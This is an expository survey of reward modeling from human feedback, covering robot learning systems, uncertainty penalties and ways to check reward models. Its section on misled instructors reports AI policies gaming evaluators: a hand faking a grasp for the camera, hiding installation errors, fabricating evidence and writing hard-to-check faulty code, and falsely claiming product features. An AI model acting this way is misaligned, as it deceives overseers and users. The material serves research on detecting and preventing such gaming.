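A comparison between two answers gives no information about a third, but a written explanation can apply to behaviour that didn't exist when the person wrote it. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) use such explanations to keep a reward model up to date in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*.

In one system, the policy is a language model that reads two answers, writes a critique and picks the better one. Rewarding only the final choice doesn't work well because the model can guess. Among several existing models, 20 to 30 per cent of correct choices came with flawed critiques. The training system therefore compares each new critique with one that a person wrote about the same two answers, and adds a bonus to the reward if the main points match.

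Most of the training examples have no human critique, so a second reward model, MetaRM, predicts the score for these. At every training step, the policy writes new critiques for the examples that do have a human critique. The system scores the new critiques against the stored human ones, and MetaRM learns from those scores before scoring the rest of the data.

MetaRM can correct its own errors because its training target comes from a separate comparison with stored human text. If the policy learns a style of critique that MetaRM overrates, the comparison gives that style a low score, and MetaRM learns to do the same. MetaRM stayed accurate throughout training when it was updated, while a version trained only at the start began with similar accuracy and gradually got worse. With some of the work running in parallel, the full method made each training step 26 per cent longer for a 7-billion-parameter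 policy and 17 per cent longer for a 32-billion-parameter one.

The correction depends on matching critiques accurately. Another language model checks whether two critiques make the same points, and it was right on 86 per cent of 49 hand-checked examples. The correction would also miss an error that appears only in examples without a human critique. The approach suits tasks in which people can write down what a good output should contain, which may not be possible for a robot grasp.

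### Penalising uncertain rewards

An engineer can also leave the reward model alone and make the policy avoid the places where it may be wrong. The simplest version subtracts some multiple c of the standard deviation from the predicted reward:

μ − c σ

Subtracting uncertainty from the predicted reward is the upper confidence bound with the sign reversed. High uncertainty is a reason to try a behaviour when the instructor can answer queries, but a reason to avoid it when no more ratings are coming. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) illustrates this with two actions, one of which has a slightly higher predicted reward but far more uncertainty. Ordinary RLHF and DPO choose the more uncertain action, although the other is more sensible.

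*Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback* (2025) applies the idea to best-of-n sampling by picking the answer with the highest lower confidence bound on its reward. The paper proves that, with high probability, the chosen answer falls short of the best one by an amount that shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the dataset's size. The confidence bound is reliable only when the dataset is large.

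The size of the penalty can be calculated rather than chosen arbitrarily. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) proposes that the reward model predict a distribution of rewards for each answer, and gives a formula for the effective reward based on that distribution. One of its two derivations assumes that the true distribution may be worse than the predicted one, and weights the KL divergence between them by λ. For a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the effective reward is μ − σ²/(2λ), so doubling the standard deviation quadruples the penalty.

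These corrections require an uncertainty estimate that rises where the reward model is wrong. When all the models in an ensemble make the same error, they agree, so the uncertainty penalty would be close to zero. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) instead measures how far an answer lies outside the range of the starting policy's answers in the reward model's feature space. This can flag unfamiliar behaviour even when several models would agree about it.

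A penalty also discourages good behaviour that nobody has rated. In the earlier example with one rating of 400 at 5 newtons, subtracting one standard deviation leaves a reward of about 346 at 5 newtons and 111 at 6, so the policy stays at 5 and never reaches the grasp that the instructor would have rated 600.

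## Using the method on real robots since 2015

Later robot systems mostly replaced the hand-chosen measurements of the 2014 grasping system with camera images. Learning from images takes many more labelled examples, so researchers had to find ways to collect judgements with less human effort. Some of these systems no longer update the reward model while the policy trains.

### Handing over a water bottle

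*Learning Dynamic Robot-to-Human Object Handover from Human Feedback* (Kupcsik, Hsu and Lee, 2016), an early successor to the grasping work, kept its Gaussian process and limited policy steps. An arm with a three-fingered hand learned to give a 1.5-litre water bottle to someone approaching at up to about one metre per second. The policy set seven controller parameters, such as how stiffly the arm resists a push and how readily the fingers let go, according to the speed of the person's hand.

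After each handover, the person could rate it from 1 to 10 or compare it with another. A single reward model learned from both. A rating enters the loss as a squared error, and a comparison enters through the predicted probability that the person prefers the first handover:

Φ((R̂₁ − R̂₂) / (√2 σ))

where σ is the noise in people's preferences. With σ at 1, predicted rewards of 8 and 7 give a probability of 0.76. So do rewards of 3 and 2, and a few ratings are enough to settle which pair of values is right. People mostly used the scale for very good or very bad handovers, where they could be confident of their judgement.

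The reward model's inputs were the seven settings and the hand speed, not measurements of what happened during the handover. It could therefore score settings the robot had never tried, and the policy trained on many such artificial examples between real handovers. But a damaged finger would change none of the inputs, unlike the broken thumb in the grasping system. Only new feedback could reveal such a fault, although the person did judge every handover.

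Kupcsik and colleagues ran five learning trials. Each trial had 40 handovers before the first policy update and ten more for each later update. They refitted the reward model to all the feedback each time. The average estimated reward rose from about 6.8 to about 8. This estimate comes from the reward model, so it is weaker evidence than the separate scores in the grasping work, but the force measurements support it. When the person stood still, good handovers took 0.4 to 0.6 seconds, while in disliked ones the robot often held on for one or two seconds. The study used one object and only a few people.

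### A success classifier that people keep correcting

For many tasks, a picture of the finished task is easier to supply than a list of measurements. In *End-to-End Robotic Reinforcement Learning without Reward Engineering*, Singh, Yang and colleagues (2019) gave a robot arm 80 pictures of each of three finished tasks: a mug on a coaster, a cloth draped over a box, and a book in an empty slot on a shelf. A neural network, the success classifier, learned to estimate the probability that a camera image shows success, and the robot's reward rose with that probability.

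When Singh and colleagues trained the classifier once and left it fixed, the robot failed all ten test attempts at every task. They also tried two ways of updating the classifier during the robot's training. One treats every image from the robot's attempts as an example of failure, which requires no human effort. The other takes the image that the classifier rated most likely to show success, of all the images since the last query, and asks a person whether the task is done.

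| Task | Robot time | Yes-or-no answers, if used | Fixed classifier | Automatic failures only | Human answers only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mug | 1.5 hours | 25 | 0% | 0% | 60% | 100% |
| Cloth | 4 hours | 50 | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Book | 3 hours | 75 | 0% | 60% | 0% | 100% |

Ten successes in ten attempts are compatible with a true success rate as low as about 75 per cent. But the fixed classifier's failures are hard to attribute to chance, and simulations with five runs per method gave similar results. In one simulation, an arm had to pick up a tennis ball and hold it 20 centimetres above the table. The combined method did much better than the others, and the fixed classifier failed in most runs.

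Singh and colleagues asked about the images the classifier rated highly, which they found more effective than asking about the most uncertain behaviour. They reasoned that the policy is trained to reach such images, so the harmful errors must be among them. This rule would catch the confident mistakes that expected policy divergence, the acquisition function from 2015, can miss.

In the combined method, a "yes" from the person adds the image to the examples of success, while a "no" adds nothing to the data because the image already counts as a failure. The person's answers therefore mainly keep real successes from being automatically labeled as failures, an error that would hinder training more as the robot improved.

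### Sketching progress over recorded video

In *Scaling data-driven robotics with reward sketching and batch reinforcement learning* (2019), Cabi, Gómez Colmenarejo and colleagues at DeepMind had people scroll through a recorded attempt and draw a curve of its progress from 0 to 1. The curve shows how close a failed attempt came, which a yes-or-no answer about one image doesn't. One person could label hundreds of frames a minute this way. Sketching works for lifting and stacking, but Cabi and colleagues say it would be hard to use for walking, which is repetitive, or for tasks in which speed matters.

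The work had several annotators, who agreed closely about which moments of an attempt were better but often not about the overall scale. The reward model therefore learned mainly from the order of frames within each attempt. If two sketched values differ by more than 0.2, the loss is

max(0, 0.1 − (R̂_better − R̂_worse))

Predictions of 0.50 and 0.45 give a loss of 0.05, while predictions of 0.50 and 0.30 give a loss of zero. A separate loss term pushes the predictions for successful frames above 0.9 and those for other frames below 0.7, which gives different attempts a common reference point.

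The finished reward model scored a store of old recordings, including some of other tasks, and the policy trained on this store without moving the robot. For rigid blocks, the store held 193 hours of experience. People sketched 894 attempts for lifting a block and 1,201 for stacking one block on another, each 2 to 3 per cent of the stored attempts. A third task, lifting a cloth, used 585 sketches and a second dataset of similar size.

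Early policies often exploited what Cabi and colleagues call delusions, which are high predicted rewards for unwanted behaviour. Annotators then sketched rewards for some of the attempts that showed the problem, and the team retrained the reward model and the policy. Two or three cycles were usually enough. The final policies lifted familiar blocks in 80 per cent of attempts, stacked them in 60 per cent and lifted the cloth in 74 per cent. With blocks that had never appeared in training, success rates fell to 50 per cent for lifting and 40 per cent for stacking. Each block figure comes from only ten starting positions.

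Policies trained without the old recordings, using only those of the target task, almost never succeeded, even with the same reward model. Adding recordings of a script that moved the arm at random raised the success rate for lifting unfamiliar blocks from 20 to 50 per cent.

The same group also ran a live version, in which an annotator refined the reward model while the robot learned to insert a USB key. The robot started with 100 sketched demonstrations and, averaged over three runs, passed 80 per cent success within eight hours, during which the annotator added about 65 sketches. So an image-based reward model can keep up with a changing policy with modest annotation work, at least when the task is narrow and the demonstrations are good.

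### Correcting the policy instead of the reward model

A frozen success classifier can also work well, despite the results with the mug, the cloth and the book. *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes HIL-SERL, a system that trains its classifier before the policy starts to learn. A person steers the robot for about five minutes to produce roughly 200 examples of success and 1,000 of failure, and adds more if the classifier makes obvious mistakes. The classifier is usually more than 95 per cent accurate on test data.

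The person then records 20 to 30 demonstrations and watches the robot practise. When the robot gets stuck or is about to go wrong, the person takes over with a 3D mouse. The policy learns from these corrections and its own attempts, and the person steps in less often as it improves.

After training, the robots succeeded in every test attempt, with 100 attempts at almost every task. The tasks included inserting memory cards, assembling a shelf and passing an object between two arms. Most took between 1 and 2.5 hours of training, and the hardest, fitting a timing belt, took six. In the task closest to the original grasping work, the robot had to pick up a loose USB connector and insert it. An imitation learner trained on the same amount of human data succeeded at this in 26 per cent of attempts.

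The corrections were essential for the harder tasks. With 200 demonstrations but no corrections, the robot succeeded 48 per cent of the time on the memory card task and never on the car dashboard task, although it still flipped an object in a pan every time. With neither demonstrations nor corrections, it learned none of the three tasks.

Luo and colleagues do not test why the policy did not exploit the frozen classifier. The corrections probably helped, because they keep returning the policy to ways of doing the task that resemble the classifier's training data. The classifier's task is also easier than a general reward model's, since a fully inserted card looks much the same however the robot inserted it.

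| Design | Human judgements per task | Reward model updated as the policy changed? | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier with queries | 80 pictures, then 25 to 75 answers | yes, throughout training | 100% (10 attempts per task) |
| Sketches of stored attempts | 585 to 1,201 sketched attempts | yes, between two or three cycles | 60 to 80% on familiar objects |
| Live sketches | 100 sketched demonstrations, then about 65 sketches | yes, throughout training | over 80% |
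| Classifier with corrections | about 1,200 labelled examples | no | 100% (usually 100 attempts) |

The tasks differ too much to rank the designs by success rate, but the first and last rows suggest that updating matters most when nobody corrects the policy directly.

### Resets, safety and the cost of an attempt

In the original system, the robot had to repeat a grasp so that the instructor could rate it. With cameras, the annotator can answer a query or draw a sketch from a recording, even days later. But the annotator can't use a recording to test a grip by nudging the object, as the researchers did when they scored the box grasps. A person also has to judge a handover by feel, so they must be present for every one.

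A robot can't practise picking something up again until the object is back in its place. Luo and colleagues either programmed the robot to do this reset or had a person do it by hand. For memory cards, the robot began each attempt with the card already in its gripper, and the researchers occasionally returned the card to a holder so that the grip would vary.

*Safety.* A policy tries bad actions while it learns, and a reward model scores them too late to prevent damage. The usual protection is a separate controller that limits what any policy can do. Cabi and colleagues confined the gripper to a space of 35 by 35 by 15 centimetres. For the USB task, they used a smaller space and a controller that limited the force. Kupcsik and colleagues chose initial settings that kept a firm grip, so that even an untrained policy would not drop the bottle.

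Mehta and Losey avoid trial and error entirely because it is slow and may be unsafe when people have their hands on the robot. Their robot learns a reward model from demonstrations, corrections and rankings, then calculates the path with the highest predicted reward. It still has to try this path in the real world, where the person can push the arm to correct it. Calculating the path reduces the practice the robot needs, but it also leads the robot straight to any path that the reward model overrates.

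Singh and colleagues used between 6,200 and 25,000 time steps of real experience. By their account, the 2017 preference work used tens of millions, even in simulation. Physical robots can learn from so little experience partly because they start with demonstrations, pretrained image networks or old recordings.

The labour that a reward model saves also matters less when practice is slow, because someone already standing beside the robot to put the object back can easily say whether the last attempt worked.

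### General reward models for robots

Each reward model described so far covers one task. Since 2025, several groups have tried to build a single model that can judge almost any task from a video and a written instruction. They start with vision-language models, which learn from huge collections of images and text. *Large Reward Models* (2026) proposes one such model and cites at least six others from 2025 and 2026.

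Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026), in *RoboReward*, trained models with 4 and 8 billion parameters to score a finished attempt from 1 (no progress) to 5 (complete). They chose a progress scale because, in simulation, policies learned nearly as well from predicted progress as from the true reward, but significantly worse from yes-or-no predictions of success.

Public robot recordings consist mostly of successful demonstrations, so a model trained on them alone has few examples of failure to learn from. The team created failures by keeping a video and changing its instruction. For example, a video of a robot putting a pepper in a pot shows partial success if the instruction is to put the pepper on a shelf, and no success if the instruction is to clean the pot. They also cut videos off before the task was finished. Other language models wrote and checked most of these labels. People scored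 progress in a second collection of about 7,300 training attempts, which included real failures, and checked every example in the test set.

Without the artificial failures, the smaller model's average error on the five-point scale rose from 0.85 to 1.45, but its error on the collection with real failures hardly changed. The artificial examples therefore seem to have broadened the range of robots and scenes in which the model could recognise failure. However, each one is either a failure somebody thought of or an unfinished stage of a good demonstration, and a policy in training may fail in quite different ways.

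The 8-billion-parameter model, with its weights fixed, then provided rewards for a real robot arm on two tasks and in two settings that were absent from the model's training data. It was compared with alternatives including Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a Google model designed for robotics, and a person who marked each attempt as a success or failure.

| Source of reward | Moving a toy monkey onto a towel | Opening a drawer |
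|---|---|---|
| No further training | 5% | 10% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |
| RoboReward, 8 billion parameters | 50% | 80% |
| Person | 75% | 90% |

A frozen, general model can clearly improve a policy on a new task without any new ratings. The remaining gap between the model and the person is in the same direction on both tasks, but it could be due to chance because there were only 20 test attempts per condition.

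The saving in human effort was small. Training lasted 6,000 steps and each attempt took at most 70, so the person needed to label at least 86 attempts, and perhaps not many more. For a single task, that is far less work than building a general reward model. A general model is worth the effort only when it serves many tasks or when robots practise unattended.

The 8-billion-parameter model's accuracy on unfamiliar recordings is uneven. It had the lowest average error of the 22 models tested, 0.67 points, but its error ranged from 0.10 on one set of pick-and-place recordings to 1.39 on recordings of two arms handling a towel. A user with a new robot therefore can't predict the model's error from the average.

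Lee and colleagues also describe individual mistakes by the Gemini model. In one video, the gripper missed the drawer handle and the drawer stayed shut, yet the model gave the attempt 5 out of 5. When they asked for a description, the model generated one in which the fingers closed around the handle and pulled. Rewarding missed grasps in this way can teach a policy to miss. The model also gave 2 out of 5 to an attempt that opened the drawer, and 5 out of 5 to one that ended with the monkey apparently still hanging above the towel.

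Across versions of a reward model tested on three simulated tasks, accuracy on held-out attempts had a correlation of 0.83 with the final performance of the policy. The held-out attempts came from the same tasks, which may explain why this correlation was strongly positive, while *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* reported a negative one for language models and a general benchmark.

### Learning from outcomes and corrections

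Another approach keeps the human label for every attempt and retrains the learned model around it. At the company Physical Intelligence, Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *π*0.6*, applied this to a large model that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. It had already learned from tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations on many robots. Their method, called RECAP, repeats three steps:

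1. The robot attempts the task. Each attempt gets a label for its outcome, and an expert may take over to correct mistakes.
2. A value function learns from all the data collected so far. It predicts how much longer the robot needs to finish, on a scale from −1 to 0, where 0 means finished.
3. The policy trains on all the data, with an extra input that marks each action as better or worse than expected.

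The value function is not a reward model in the strict sense, because the reward comes from the outcome labels. Its job is to work out which parts of a long attempt helped. Suppose the longest possible attempt is 1,000 steps, so each step costs 0.001. If the predicted value rises from −0.40 to −0.30 over 50 steps, the advantage of those actions is

−0.05 + (−0.30) − (−0.40) = +0.05

because the robot made 100 steps' worth of progress in 50. If it drops a shirt and the value falls to −0.45 instead, the advantage is −0.10.

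The policy then learns by imitation, and the extra input can be set to steer it toward the better kind of action. RECAP therefore mainly changes which actions the policy chooses from those a robot or person has already taken in attempts with known outcomes. This should make errors in the value function less dangerous than errors in an ordinary reward model, although a large neural network can still produce new movements.

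New behaviour gets an outcome label in the next cycle, when the value function learns from it. The old data stay in the training set, so the value function reflects a mixture of demonstrations, earlier policies and the latest one. It may therefore undervalue situations that only the latest policy handles well. Amin and colleagues accepted this because the simple estimate was reliable and still allowed large improvements.

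RECAP reportedly more than doubled the number of completions per hour on some of the hardest tasks and roughly halved the failure rate. One robot made espresso for 13 hours, and another folded unfamiliar laundry in a new home for more than two hours. These tasks are much longer and more varied than lifting a box, but the robots also learned from far more demonstrations than most laboratories have.

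Corrections have become common in other recent work. *Semantics-to-Contact* (2026) lists several systems that use them to improve large pretrained robot policies. *ReF-HIL* (2026) starts each of its five tasks with 20 demonstrations, then adds corrections given through a 3D mouse. It uses HIL-SERL as one of its baselines.

Correcting a robot requires someone who can steer it through the task, a skill that ratings were meant to make unnecessary. Steering is practical with the grippers in HIL-SERL, which can only open, close or stay as they are, but it would be much harder with the five-fingered hand used in 2014.

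## Checking the reward model and the finished policy

Engineers still need to check that the reward model is right about what the policy does now, whether people rate the policy, compare its rollouts or correct it by hand. They often measure the reward model's accuracy on a standard set of pairs, but *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) points out that RLHF applies it only to the current policy's outputs on the training prompts.

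### A check for each round

A check on current behaviour takes five steps:

1. Pause training and draw rollouts at random from the current policy, under the conditions it trains in. An acquisition function should not choose them, because it favours unusual cases.
2. Store the reward model's predictions and hide them from the instructor. Mix in some older pairs that the model never trained on, and hide which policy produced each rollout.
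3. Have the instructor judge everything in one session, and have a second person judge the same pairs.
4. Compare the judgements with the predictions.
5. Only then add the fresh judgements to the training data.

Instructors who can see the reward model's predicted score may lean towards it when they are unsure, which would inflate the measured agreement. Judging old and fresh pairs together keeps a change in the instructor's standards from being mistaken for a change in the model. Because a model can memorise the pairs it trains on, it is tested on the fresh judgements before they are added to the training data. This delays their use in training only slightly.

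Accuracy measures only whether the reward model ranks a pair of rollouts correctly. If the model predicts probabilities, the engineer can also check their calibration. When the model gives the first rollout a 90 per cent chance of being preferred, people should prefer it about 90 per cent of the time. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* measured calibration on the training policy's own answers. The average gap between predicted probability and actual frequency was 0.074 for the adjusted judge and 0.141 for another judge built on the same model.

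Liu and colleagues recommend measures closer to how the reward model will be used, such as the quality of the answers it picks from a group. For example, the reward model could score eight fresh rollouts, and people could compare the highest-scoring one with one of the others. This tests the high end of the scale, where the policy mostly searches during training.

### From 78 to 62 per cent

Suppose a reward model agrees with people on 156 of 200 old pairs and 124 of 200 fresh ones. An approximate 95 per cent interval for a proportion p from n pairs is p ± 1.96 √(p(1 − p)/n), which gives:

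```
old pairs      78%  ± 5.7 points      72% to 84%
fresh pairs    62%  ± 6.7 points      55% to 69%
drop           16   ± 8.8 points      7 to 25 points
```

A drop this large is unlikely to be due to chance, but the fresh pairs may be harder to judge. As a policy improves, its rollouts often become more alike, and people's choices between them become less predictable.

The second person's judgements help to separate the two explanations. Let A be the share of fresh pairs on which the two people agree. If they judge independently and have the same preferences, a model that always picked the more popular rollout would match one of them at a rate between

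A and ½ + ½ √(2A − 1)

If A is 80 per cent, the best possible score is between 80 and 89 per cent, so a reward model that scores 62 per cent is making avoidable errors. If A is 54 per cent, the best possible score is between 54 and 64 per cent, so a model that scores 62 per cent is already close to it.

In the first case, the drop in accuracy justifies pausing policy updates and collecting ratings of current behaviour, but it doesn't show that the policy has become worse. A reward model that is right 62 per cent of the time still does better than chance, and the policy may have improved under it. To find out, people have to compare rollouts from the current policy and an earlier one without knowing which is which.

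Small checks are much less precise. With 20 fresh pairs, the interval around 62 per cent runs from about 41 to 83 per cent. Reliably detecting a drop from 78 to 73 per cent takes roughly 1,150 pairs in each group. These figures assume that the pairs are independent, so 200 pairs from ten prompts provide less information than 200 pairs from 200 prompts.

### Warning signs between checks

Some signals cost little or nothing to monitor and can show that a full check is due early:

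| Warning sign | Possible harmless cause | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted reward rises while human judgement stays flat | the instructor has become stricter | behaviour that the instructor overrates too |
| Disagreement within an ensemble grows | the policy has found something new and good | errors that all the models share |
| Queries suddenly increase | a new situation that needs a few ratings | faults that leave the model's inputs unchanged |
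| Some scores are unusually high | the policy has improved | small overestimates spread over many rollouts |

To compare predicted reward across training rounds, the engineer should score rollouts from every round with the same saved reward model and leave the scores unnormalised, because refitting and normalisation both change the scale. Blind comparisons with a fixed earlier policy are a better measure of human judgement than average ratings, because changes in the instructor's standards affect comparisons less.

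The number of label queries jumped in this way when the grasping robot's thumb broke. A system that sends queries on a fixed schedule, as the 2017 Atari work did, would not have given this signal.

The reward model sometimes predicts an impossibly high score, such as 1,150 on a scale that ends at 1,000, which can only come from extrapolation. Most overestimates are less obvious, so someone should watch the few highest-scoring rollouts in every round.

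### A measure outside the reward model

Average predicted reward can't serve as the final result, because training favors behavior that the reward model overrates as well as behavior that is actually good. Daniel and colleagues (2014) avoided this problem by grading grasps in three categories that they used only after the experiments. Their performance curve for the hand-written reward dips slightly at one point, which they note is possible because the curve shows these grades, not the reward the robot was trained on.

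The categories also included a slight disturbance of the box to directly test stability, which the ratings might have missed. However, the measure was only partly independent of the ratings, because the same small group of researchers rated the grasps and designed the categories. Any misunderstanding they shared about what makes a good grasp would have affected both measures.

Hidden test cases can measure how well a language model writes programs. For advice, the measure may be what happened after someone followed it. Neither the reward model nor the policy should train on the measure, because the policy could then exploit it too.

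### When the instructor is misled

Repeated feedback doesn't always let a person spot and correct undesired behaviour, although DeepMind's *Learning through human feedback* argues that it does. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), which covers the same joint project, describes a simulated robot that was supposed to grasp objects but learned to place its hand between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be grasping. The check described above would have shown excellent agreement between the people and the reward model, because both were making the same mistake.

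More comparisons from that camera would not have helped. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, prove a general version of this for instructors who see only part of what happens. Let o be what the instructor sees during a rollout, B(τ|o) the probability the instructor then gives to each possible rollout τ, and G(τ) its true value. If each rollout always looks the same to the instructor, then even with unlimited comparisons the reward model learns

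Σ B(τ|o) G(τ)

apart from an added constant. This is how good the rollout looks, given the instructor's beliefs. The proof assumes that instructors choose according to the Bradley–Terry formula, which Lang, Foote and colleagues regard as optimistic.

In one published example, an assistant installs software and can hide error messages. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a successful installation is worth 10 and a failed one −5. An instructor who sees no error message thinks success is 80 per cent likely, and so scores a clean log at 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (−5) = 7. A failed installation therefore scores −5 if the error is visible and 7 if it is hidden. Collecting a hundred times as many ratings would reduce random error in the scores to a tenth, but the policy would still gain 12 points by hiding the message.

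Lang, Foote and colleagues use the term "deceptive inflation" for a policy making its performance look better than it is. They also describe overjustification, in which the policy sacrifices some actual performance to make a better impression, for example by producing longer logs than the user needs. Under their assumptions, a policy that looks best to the raters but isn't must show at least one of the two.

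### More convincing, but no more correct?

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested the problem with people in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. In one task, a 7-billion-parameter model answered questions about long passages and argued for its answers. In the other, a model of similar size wrote programs. For 250 questions per task, evaluators judged outputs from before and after training, with three minutes for each answer or ten for each program. The question-answering task used two reward models, one trained on general chatbot preferences and the other on judgements of similar arguments. The programming model was rewarded for passing the two easiest test cases, to imitate the simple tests that people tend to write.

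| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong outputs approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, general | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Questions, task-specific | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programs | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Training barely changed how often the models were correct. Evaluators spent slightly longer on the programs written after training and wrote slightly more tests for them, so laziness doesn't explain the evaluators' errors. The trained models gave more consistent arguments for wrong answers and invented more believable evidence. Their faulty programs were harder to read, and some passed every test an evaluator wrote. Wen and colleagues warn that developers who spot-check a few outputs can be misled in the same way.

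Chandna, Fluri and Carroll dispute that ordinary RLHF caused this in their 2026 critique, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*. They examined the code for the question task and found that the reward model never saw the passage and the policy saw only a shortened version. In about 86 to 88 per cent of cases, GPT-4o judged that this version lacked the information needed to answer. The policy therefore had little chance of being correct, and the reward model couldn't have recognised a correct answer anyway.

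Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the general reward model, full passages, a newer language model and step-by-step reasoning. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 per cent. When they withheld the previously missing information again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed near chance, although it no longer fell as the predicted reward rose. They did not repeat the human study or test the task-specific reward model.

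*Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, another version of the critique, includes a reply from the original team. The team says it withheld the passage on purpose, because people with little time can't check a long article either and many companies shorten inputs to save computing. That is a reasonable situation to study, but the 2024 paper did not describe it and presented its setup as standard practice.

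The human results still show that people approved more wrong answers after this training, but the critique weakens the claim that this happens by default. It weakens the programming result less, because shortened inputs affected about a third of the problems, and Chandna and colleagues would be somewhat surprised if that explained most of the effect. Together, the two studies suggest that training is most likely to produce persuasive answers instead of correct ones when the reward can't distinguish between them.

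### Giving the instructor better information

OpenAI added thick white lines to the scene so that people could judge the simulated hand's depth. On a real robot, a second camera or a contact sensor could serve the same purpose. When possible, it is better still to measure directly whether an object has been lifted, since a hand that is only in front of it can't lift it.

Another remedy is to delay the feedback. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained chatbots to advise shoppers. The shopper's true utility was 0 for buying nothing, −1 for buying something unsuitable, and otherwise the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid. Paying $1,000 when $800 would have been enough gives 0.8. When feedback came right after the conversation, satisfaction rose during training while true utility fell below zero. One chatbot claimed that two televisions had the 8K resolution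 a customer wanted, though neither did.

In the other condition, evaluators saw a simulated outcome of the purchase before giving feedback, and both satisfaction and true utility rose. The simulation can contain mistakes, but the chatbot can't gain by exaggerating if its claims don't influence the simulated outcome. A language model played the shoppers and evaluators during training, but a later study with human participants also favoured this delayed feedback.

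User satisfaction is a doubtful substitute for accuracy even before a model is trained on it. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) gave one chatbot different instructions and had about 400 people use it in two studies. The version told to put accuracy first was 81.9 per cent accurate on a test in which a simulated user pushed for wrong answers, compared with 59.6 per cent for the version without special instructions, but people found it less respectful and less satisfying. They had used the chatbot to discuss opinions or improve emails, not to answer the test questions, so they weren't knowingly preferring wrong answers. A reward model trained on their satisfaction would still have favoured the less accurate version.

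Assisted evaluation helps instructors judge, for example with critiques written by another model, extra test cases or a debate between two models. Wen and colleagues consider this promising but say most such methods have not been tested on subtle, misleading errors. An assistant that misses the same errors as the instructor could also make the instructor more confident in a wrong judgement.

A small audit can show whether a remedy works. Someone with more time or better measurements re-examines a random sample of the outputs that the instructor approved. If the sample has 30 outputs and all are sound, up to about 10 per cent of approvals could still be wrong.

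### When to query again, go back or stop

The evidence supports these rules, although no experiment here compared complete sets of stopping rules:

| Finding | Response |
|---|---|
| The reward model agrees less with people on fresh behaviour, though people agree with each other | Keep the policy fixed, collect ratings of what it does now, refit the model and check it on another fresh sample |
| People prefer an earlier policy in blind comparisons, or the independent measure has fallen | Return to the earlier policy, but keep the ratings of the later one |
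| Audits show that the instructor approves bad behaviour | Stop collecting ratings until the instructor has better information |
| The independent measure has reached its target, or several rounds of new ratings have brought no improvement | Stop training and run a final test |

Returning to an earlier policy requires saved copies of both the policy and the data from each round. The ratings of the later policy are worth keeping because they identify behaviour that the reward model had overrated. If the reward model is refitted without them, the earlier policy could make the same mistake again.

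A single bad result may be due to chance. If each round's check has a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm, ten rounds have a 40 per cent risk of at least one. If the current policy wins only 85 of 200 blind comparisons with the earlier one, it is probably worse, but if it wins 95, it may be just as good. Unless the behaviour is dangerous, it makes sense to repeat the check on new rollouts before discarding a round of training.

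Choosing the saved policy with the highest test score also inflates that score. Suppose ten policies all succeed 80 per cent of the time, and each gets 50 test attempts. The highest of the ten scores will average about 88 per cent through luck alone, so the final success rate has to be measured on new attempts made after the choice.
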